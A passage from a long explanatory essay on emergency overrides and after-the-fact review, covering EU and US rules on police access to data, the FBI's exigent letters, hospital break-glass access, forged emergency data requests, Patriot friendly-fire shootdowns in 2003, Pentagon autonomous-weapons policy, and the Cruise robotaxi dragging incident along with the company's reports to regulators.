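| If the answer is no | Stop, no use in court, strict limits on information about Americans | Withdraw the order, delete the data or restrict its use | Stop, delete all data and results |

The European deadlines are much shorter than the American one, but they apply only to the request for approval. Neither EU provision sets a deadline for the judge's answer. If police apply after 24 hours and the court takes a week, police could run the cameras for eight days unless national law prevents it. An American wiretap ends after seven days even if the judge has not acted. The safest design would combine a short deadline for the request with an automatic end if no approval arrives.

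An automatic end would help less with user data, because the police already have the data once the company sends it. To have a similar effect, the law would have to lock the data until the judge answered, which would defeat the purpose if the police needed it that afternoon to find a kidnapped child.

Deletion also protects some people better than others. A camera that 2,000 people pass every hour would check 48,000 faces in a day. Deleting the scans returns nearly all of these people to their earlier position, because no officer looked at their scans. It does much less for a man the police questioned in front of his colleagues after the camera recognised him. Restricting data instead of deleting it also has some value, because a defendant may need the data to prove that the police broke the rules.

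### The FBI's exigent letters

Approval afterwards can also fail because nobody checks that it is given. After the September 2001 attacks, the FBI's New York office wrote letters to telephone companies, urgently requesting calling records and promising that subpoenas would follow. A unit at FBI headquarters, the Communications Analysis Unit, copied the letter and used it for years. Three telephone companies had placed employees in the unit's offices, which made it very easy to ask for records.

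In a typical letter, the FBI requested records "due to exigent circumstances" and said it had already submitted requests for subpoenas to federal prosecutors, who would serve them as soon as possible. The Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct within the department, examined these "exigent letters" in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) and found at least 739 from 2003 to 2005, covering roughly 3,000 telephone numbers. Many did not involve an emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked prosecutors for a subpoena.

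His second report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Informal Requests for Telephone Records* (2010), counted 722 letters between March 2003 and November 2006, or about four a week. Staff sometimes asked for records without a letter, by email, by telephone or on a sticky note. In one case the FBI obtained records of calls by American newspaper reporters working in Indonesia, and its director later apologised to their editors.

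The legal process that should have followed was usually a *national security letter*, a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge. The letter has to relate to an authorised national security investigation, and only certain senior officials can sign it. Nobody in the Communications Analysis Unit could do so, so after obtaining records the unit had to ask other FBI offices to issue the letter. Those offices often had no suitable investigation open, or did not know why anyone had wanted the records, and a backlog of requests built up. In 2006 senior officials signed several "blanket" letters to cover records that the FBI already had, but the Inspector General found these improper too.

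American law allowed a company to volunteer records in an emergency, if it believed someone was in danger of death or serious injury. The FBI later tried to justify the letters on this ground, but the Inspector General did not accept that. The letters had not described any such danger, and in many cases there was none.

The letters resembled a system of approval afterwards but lacked its safeguards. The subpoena had no deadline, the unit could keep the records even if it never came, and nobody outside the unit kept count. The promise of a subpoena probably made things worse, because it gave company employees a reason not to ask questions. The practice came to light only because in 2006 Congress ordered the Inspector General to audit national security letters.

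The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007. Agents who need records in an emergency now have to use the legal exception, get a senior official's approval and write down the facts that make it an emergency. The telephone companies' employees moved out of the FBI's offices. The FBI also removed records for which it could find no legal basis and set up an office to monitor compliance. Emergency requests again require an actual emergency and a named approver, although the approver still works for the FBI.

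### Hospital records and the broken glass

*Break-glass access* lets someone override the normal permissions of a computer system in an emergency, and the system logs the override for review. The name comes from fire alarms behind a glass pane, which anyone can break but which leaves visible evidence when broken. Hospitals need something like this because a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to find out within minutes which drugs the patient takes. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency.

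*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of logs from a hospital record system in central Norway. Employees who lacked permission to open a record could do so by giving a reason, and they did this about 295,000 times that month. Of 99,352 patients, 54% had their records opened this way, and 43% of the 12,258 users did it at least once.

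Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the exceptions were too common to be treated as exceptions. They also thought that nobody could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was so long and the reasons in it, many of them chosen from a ready-made list, were so uninformative. At one minute per entry, reviewing the month's log would take more than 4,900 hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 30 people.

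The problem was mostly that ordinary permissions were too narrow. If staff need emergency access whenever a patient changes department or a colleague asks for help, they will use it dozens of times a month without thinking. The employees who used it that month averaged 56 times each. When someone opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity, it then looks like every other use. The best remedy is to give staff ordinary access for routine work, so that emergency access becomes rare enough to examine. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the logs to decide which permissions to change.

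Software can also do part of the reviewing. Hospital databases often contain the reason for an access. For instance, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened the record. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre used this data to explain accesses at the University of Michigan Health System. Their method found an explanation for more than 94% of them.

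If the method did as well on the Norwegian overrides, up to about 17,700 a month would still need a human reviewer. It would probably do worse, because the Michigan figure covers all accesses, whereas staff use overrides when they have no recorded connection to the patient. An access with an explanation can still be improper, because a nurse with a good reason to open a record may also read parts of it out of curiosity.

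European investigators may face the same problem of volume. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 600 providers in Ireland could receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year under the e-Evidence Regulation. Even 100,000 would be about 400 every working day. Orders that only identify a user do not go to the Irish authorities for review, but the more orders that do, the harder it will be to give each emergency order attention within its 96 hours. The Regulation requires the European Commission to evaluate the system, including its effect on fundamental rights, by August 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023).

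### Showing the doctor less

Another approach is to limit what an override reveals, so that less depends on the review. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes a system that uses the patient's vital signs to choose which parts of the record to open. The doctor logs in, and a fingerprint or similar measurement identifies the patient. Medical devices then send the system readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.

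From these readings, the software works out which emergencies the patient is having, such as a cardiac arrest or a lack of oxygen. It looks these up in a fixed map that links each emergency to relevant labels in medical records. If *S* is the set of emergencies it has detected and *E* is the set of links in the map, then the labels it may open are

*L* = { *l* : (*s*, *l*) is in *E* for at least one *s* in *S* }

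A patient with two emergencies therefore gets the labels for both. A separate authority checks the request and issues a digital token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and an expiry time. The database releases only episodes of care that carry a permitted label, and the system logs the use of the token. Patients cannot block this access by refusing consent in advance.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the idea on artificial records in six kinds of emergency. With 500 items in the record, the system showed 110 for an injured patient and 35 for one with low blood sugar, so it withheld between 78% and 93% of the items. With 1,000 items, it withheld between 85.4% and 95.5%.

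According to these figures, the filter hides a lot. It is harder to make sure that it hides nothing the doctor needs, and the simulation did not test that with real patients or doctors. For example, an injured patient may be taking a blood thinner for an old heart problem. If the hospital recorded the drug under a heart label and the map does not link that label to injuries, the surgeon will not see it. The first readings may also point to the wrong emergency, since low blood sugar can look very like a stroke.

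Keeping the map fixed is sensible because auditors can then predict and check what it does. But a hospital would need to let doctors go beyond it and log when they do, which would bring back a smaller version of break-glass access. The proposal also wouldn't address overrides for routine work, because there is no emergency for the devices to detect. It seems most useful for the rare true emergency, after a hospital has corrected its ordinary permissions.

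### Criminals who pose as police

All these safeguards depend on the person claiming an emergency being who they say they are. US law still lets a technology company choose to hand over a customer's data when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, and no judge has to confirm the request later. Criminals noticed that they could find out where a stranger lives by sending a convincing message from a police email address.

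In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. Some hackers used the data to harass people. Both companies usually complied with emergency requests. Apple had provided data for 93% of those it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta had provided at least some data for 77% of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. In a 2023 case, US prosecutors alleged that a man had used a Bangladeshi police officer's hacked email account to get a user's address and telephone number from a social media company.

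On 4 November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminal forum posts about emergency data requests had increased since August. Sellers offered access to hacked government email accounts, and one also offered to guide buyers through making a request. The FBI said criminals rely on urgency to make companies skip their usual analysis. It advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, check that the legal codes cited fit the supposed sender, and contact that sender if anything seemed wrong.

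A request from a hacked account can pass any check that only looks at the email address, so companies have added other checks. Many accept requests only through a portal where police officers must first register and prove who they are. Staff can also call the police agency on a number they found independently. Verifying requests this way is difficult because the United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies and requests also come from abroad.

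In November 2024, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported figures from Kodex, a company that runs such a portal for technology firms. Kodex had handled 1,597 emergency requests in about a year, and 485 of them (30%) had failed a second round of verification. A failure does not prove fraud, since a real officer may fill in a form badly or fail to answer. But if only one in ten of the failed requests was fraudulent, about 3% of all the emergency requests were fake.

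The rule for skipping a blood test also applies here. If 3% of requests are fake, a telephone call has about a 3% chance of exposing a fraud, and it takes only a few minutes. Giving a stalker someone's address can get that person killed, so a company should nearly always call before releasing the records.

Requiring a court's approval afterwards would add some protection. A judge cannot review a request that no real police officer made, but if the company had to receive the court's confirmation within a few days, it would notice when none came. It would then know it had been tricked and could warn the customer, perhaps before the criminal acted. The same rule would have exposed the exigent letters sooner.

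The e-Evidence Regulation does not give companies this signal, because the police seek validation from their own judge or prosecutor. It does provide for a secure network for EU countries to exchange information, which should make forged emails less useful. Someone who stole a real officer's login could still send an order that looked genuine, and the company would have eight hours to obey it. If an order is incomplete or contains obvious errors, the company can ask for clarification and does not have to hand over the data until it gets an answer.

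## Air defence: Patriot crews with seconds to check a machine

The crew of a Patriot battery, which the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft, may have less than a minute to decide whether the warning on its screen is real, whereas a company that receives a suspicious emergency request can telephone the police before it answers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. They also shot down at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles they fired at, and probably the ninth, so slowing the crews down would have risked letting missiles through.

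### From a radar track to a launch

A battery's radar follows each object in the sky as a *track*. A computer uses the track's flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and the screen shows a symbol for that category. One category is the *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to classify the object as hostile. But a friendly aircraft may not answer if its transponder is broken or the battery doesn't have the right codes.

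Two soldiers watch the screens in a truck-mounted control station. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that this mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and came home confident in it.

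Like Patriot's automatic mode, the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground acts unless a person overrides it. But the jet's system can only fly a recovery manoeuvre, while Patriot can kill someone if it misclassifies a target.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second one began its descent, its flight path matched a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

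The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which listed eight contributing factors. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

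The battery also had little information about the wider airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that more information would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer was likely to reclassify it as the aircraft's path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for it has a strong reason to fire quickly.

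The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence without asking anyone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed those rules and had not been negligent, and that nobody was punished. The fast decision was therefore admissible under the rules, but the crew's only independent check was the IFF query, and a missing reply could mean either a missile or a Tornado with a broken transponder. The reduced evidence standard was too weak, and the crew had little chance of making up for it.

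### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. But radars of the same design can make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker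 evidence than it seemed.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, reports, partly from unnamed sources, that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's position. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

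An officer at the command centre had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire and had either forgotten or never known that the battery was in automatic mode. The launchers were on standby, so that order was the last human decision needed for a launch. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

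The accounts differ in places. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch itself. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished NBC News story, quotes Central Command's finding that the battery broke proper procedures in reaching launch status, but does not say how. Hawley believes that the original track was false, caused by radar interference, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for a missile that did not exist. Riggs's sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes it very hard for any review to settle these questions.

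The reviewers also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the officer had done what the Army trained its crews to do. Central Command decided that no punishment was warranted and took more than 20 months to publish its findings.

According to Riggs, officers at a battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile and received an order to launch. They had more time, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire but held back because its officers no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

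### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found three main weaknesses. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

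The panel counted nine engagements of enemy missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system correctly flags every missile and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of friendly flights, the chance that a missile warning is real is

9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

Even if the system mistook only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, there would be about 10 false warnings, and a warning would be real only 47% of the time. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. With 200 of them, the chance that a warning was real would fall to about 4%. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because crews had learned to dismiss many false tracks and some appeared before the war began. But a crew that trusts every warning makes a serious mistake when real missiles are this rare.

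The Army had taught its crews to do almost exactly that. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the warnings did not reach the training courses, which drilled set routines. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

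Better training would help but may not be enough. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described a Patriot crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Real missiles are also too rare to give crews the regular practice and quick feedback that make expert intuition reliable. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

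Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion and called for operators to have more control. After the war, Hawley's team watched a 2006 test of new Patriot software and saw that mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, still occurred far too often. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard.

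The Navy had a similar accident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles at Navy ships for months. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a radio call, "Stop shooting at us", and reports that the Navy later relieved the ship's captain. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy's summary listed several causes, including too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group.

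### What slower decisions would cost

A ballistic missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. If a crew spends 30 seconds checking its identity, the missile comes 30 kilometres closer, and the interceptor still needs time to reach it. In a mass attack, a crew that needs 20 seconds for each of 10 missiles will decide about the last one more than three minutes after the first appeared, and by then the last missile may have landed.

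Hawley criticises how the Army used automatic mode but does not want to abolish it, because he thinks a large attack would overwhelm human operators and that operators who trust the system too little can also get people killed. Iraqi missiles were a danger in 2003. The first one that Patriot shot down over Kuwait threatened an area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, according to Army commanders whom Riggs cites.

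After the second shootdown, the Air Force no longer let the batteries fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistake less likely, but missile attacks often leave too little time to ask for permission. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. In 2017 the Air Force still had the final say over Patriot launches.

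The 2003 record therefore supports neither full automation nor a human decision for every launch. How much to automate should depend on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are likely to be in the sky. Automatic fire is easier to justify during a mass attack on an area closed to friendly flights than on a night when hundreds of friendly aircraft are returning to base.

### Checks that can happen earlier

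Under the rule for skipping a blood test, staff hardly ever have a good reason to skip a check they can make the day before, because it delays nothing during an attack. Several of the 2003 failures were skipped checks of this kind.

| Problem in 2003 | Check or fix before the engagement |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria were too broad | Match them to the missiles the enemy has |
| The Tornado's transponder failed without warning | Test every transponder after take-off and make the cockpit warning cover all faults |
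| The battery lacked IFF codes and a data link | Withhold permission to fire, except in an obvious attack, until it has them |
| Flight routes ignored the Patriot batteries | Give returning aircraft safe corridors |
| A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but units in Kuwait did not hear about them | Send such reports to every battery and pilot |
| "Ready" triggered an automatic launch | Have crews confirm the firing mode before anyone gives that order |

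The British board's reviewers recommended the transponder fixes, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command centres and better classification software among the changes made after the war. The U.S. Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classification.

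Some checks have to come before the Army buys a weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history supports this argument, because the Army spent decades trying to train people to supervise an automatic mode that gave them few chances to intervene.

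### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires some of these earlier checks. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean approving every shot.

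Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and whether operators can understand and control it.

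The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, and Patriot shot down both aircraft in 2003 because it had mistakenly classified something as a missile.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but nobody can waive the legal review. The directive does not seem to define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. It would be safer if a waiver lapsed after six months unless the full review had taken place, and the armed forces could still act quickly.

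These rules may already have changed. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order in June to speed up military use of AI. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report carried by Formosa Deportiva. That period ended in early September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, which people still interpret differently. The definitions determine which weapons need the senior review.

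The Pentagon has also sped up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials can grant temporary approval if tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and must sign an explanation for every refusal. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons in operations. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

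Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since drones can kill people while officials are still deciding. But officials who have to justify only refusals will find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written reason for temporary approvals too would remove that bias and give later reviewers a record to examine.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Software that only suggests targets generally does not need the directive's senior review, because a person still selects them. How much protection that person provides depends on what they can check.

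In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found about 90% of its identifications correct. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving an air strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

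The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Those rules don't show how long analysts actually spent on each target. The officers spoke anonymously, but their account is specific, and several of them described the same kind of brief check.

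If a tenth of 37,000 identifications were wrong, 3,700 people would be misidentified, and checking that a target was male would catch very few of the errors. Unlike a Patriot crew, analysts could have checked most names days before a strike. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working 10 hours a day would have finished the whole list in 37 days. A strike may have to happen quickly once someone finds the target, but analysts can usually establish who the target is before then.

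Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a US Army officer using Maven, a US targeting system, could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it. The higher figure is the officer's estimate, not a rate measured in combat, and it does not show how much work other people had already done on each target.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage AI systems that initiate actions while people monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, quotes the Pentagon's reply that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply could be true whether the human spends an hour or 20 seconds on each target. Armed forces could make the claim much easier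 to assess by recording how long each approval took, what evidence the approver opened and how often approvers rejected the AI's suggestions.

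## Driverless cars: the stop manoeuvre and the remote operator

A driverless taxi has no crew to take over in an emergency. When it cannot continue normally, it performs a *fallback*, an action its makers chose in advance, usually some form of stopping. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco stopped after a collision and then moved again with a woman underneath it. In December 2025, other cars in the city stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff who could not keep up.

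### How a driverless car stops

The fallback should bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the stop need not be the least risky option.

A fault in the car can trigger the fallback. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, described five levels of fault in documents it filed with a California regulator.

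| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
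| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the less driving the car attempts. Pulling over clears the road for traffic and fire engines, but the car has to steer past cyclists and parked vehicles. Stopping in the lane takes very little driving but leaves the car blocking traffic, which is especially dangerous on a freeway.

After a collision, Cruise's cars ran a separate process that estimated how serious the impact was, partly from the kind of object and the side of the car it had hit. The car made an emergency stop after a serious impact and an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road, after a milder one.

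### What remote staff can and cannot do

When a driverless car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to remote staff, who look at the car's camera images and advise it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that staff at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, do not steer or drive its cars. Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which examined seven companies.

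Remote staff are too slow to prevent most crashes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels about 18 feet in the half-second it takes for a picture to reach an overseas worker and an answer to come back. The worker also needs time to react. Remote advice is therefore useful mainly when the car has stopped or can safely wait.

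Remote workers can also give a car wrong advice. All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. None of the companies would say how often their staff help a car, so outsiders cannot work out how many staff a fleet would need in an emergency.

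A driverless car that loses contact with remote staff typically pulls off the road. To do so, it must find a safe place to stop by itself, which may be what it needed help with.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk ahead of them, against the pedestrian signal. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate what followed. Koopman combined Exponent's timings with those in a law firm's report.

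| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has sped up to 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 before | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
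| 0.25 before | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 after | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 after | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 after | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a fault response |
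| 8.8 after | It comes to its final stop |

During the second movement the car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's software worked out where an impact had happened from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It rated this as less serious than a frontal impact, so it directed the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

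A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on after a pause of about a twentieth of a second. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped when it did only because it registered the odd wheel movements as a fault. Otherwise, Koopman writes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

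### Where was the pedestrian?

Pulling over protects people from the danger of a car stopped in traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or underneath it. Cruise had authorised the manoeuvre in advance without requiring the software to confirm this first.

After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it already allowed for the car having hit someone. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough, because the software also needed the person's location. Koopman argues that a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be under it. If it can't, it should wait for remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

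This check was well worth the wait under the rule for skipping a blood test. Waiting would have blocked one lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, probably for a minute or so. The car had just hit something that might be a person, so the check had a substantial chance of changing the decision, and moving wrongly could be fatal. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred quick pullovers because people had criticised its cars for blocking San Francisco's streets. Blocked streets were a real problem, but they did not justify moving after a collision with a possible pedestrian.

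The investigators disagree more about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided it, and that the Cruise car might not have either. But by Exponent's own figures, the car would have missed the woman if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, about half a second earlier than it did. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating towards her while she was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be clear in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down. Exponent is as critical as Koopman of the second movement, and says an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

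### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to examine its response. Cruise met several regulators and city officials that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

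Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging. They were due one day and ten days after the crash. The 30-day report included it. Journalists saw a video that ended before the dragging began.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had become fixated on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan, but found no proof that they had meant to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the firm did not interview the regulators, so it heard mainly Cruise's side. Even on that account, the post-event review failed because the regulators depended on Cruise for the evidence and Cruise left out the most important fact. A rule could require companies to hand over the full recording within a day, with a written list of every movement the car made after the impact. This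 would make it much harder to leave out such a fact by accident and easier to punish a company that did so deliberately.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise recalled 950 cars and cut 24% of its workforce, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing the permits probably hurt it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

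### The San Francisco power cut

The Cruise car moved before remote staff could check. Two years later, some of Waymo's cars blocked streets because they were waiting for remote staff to check.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

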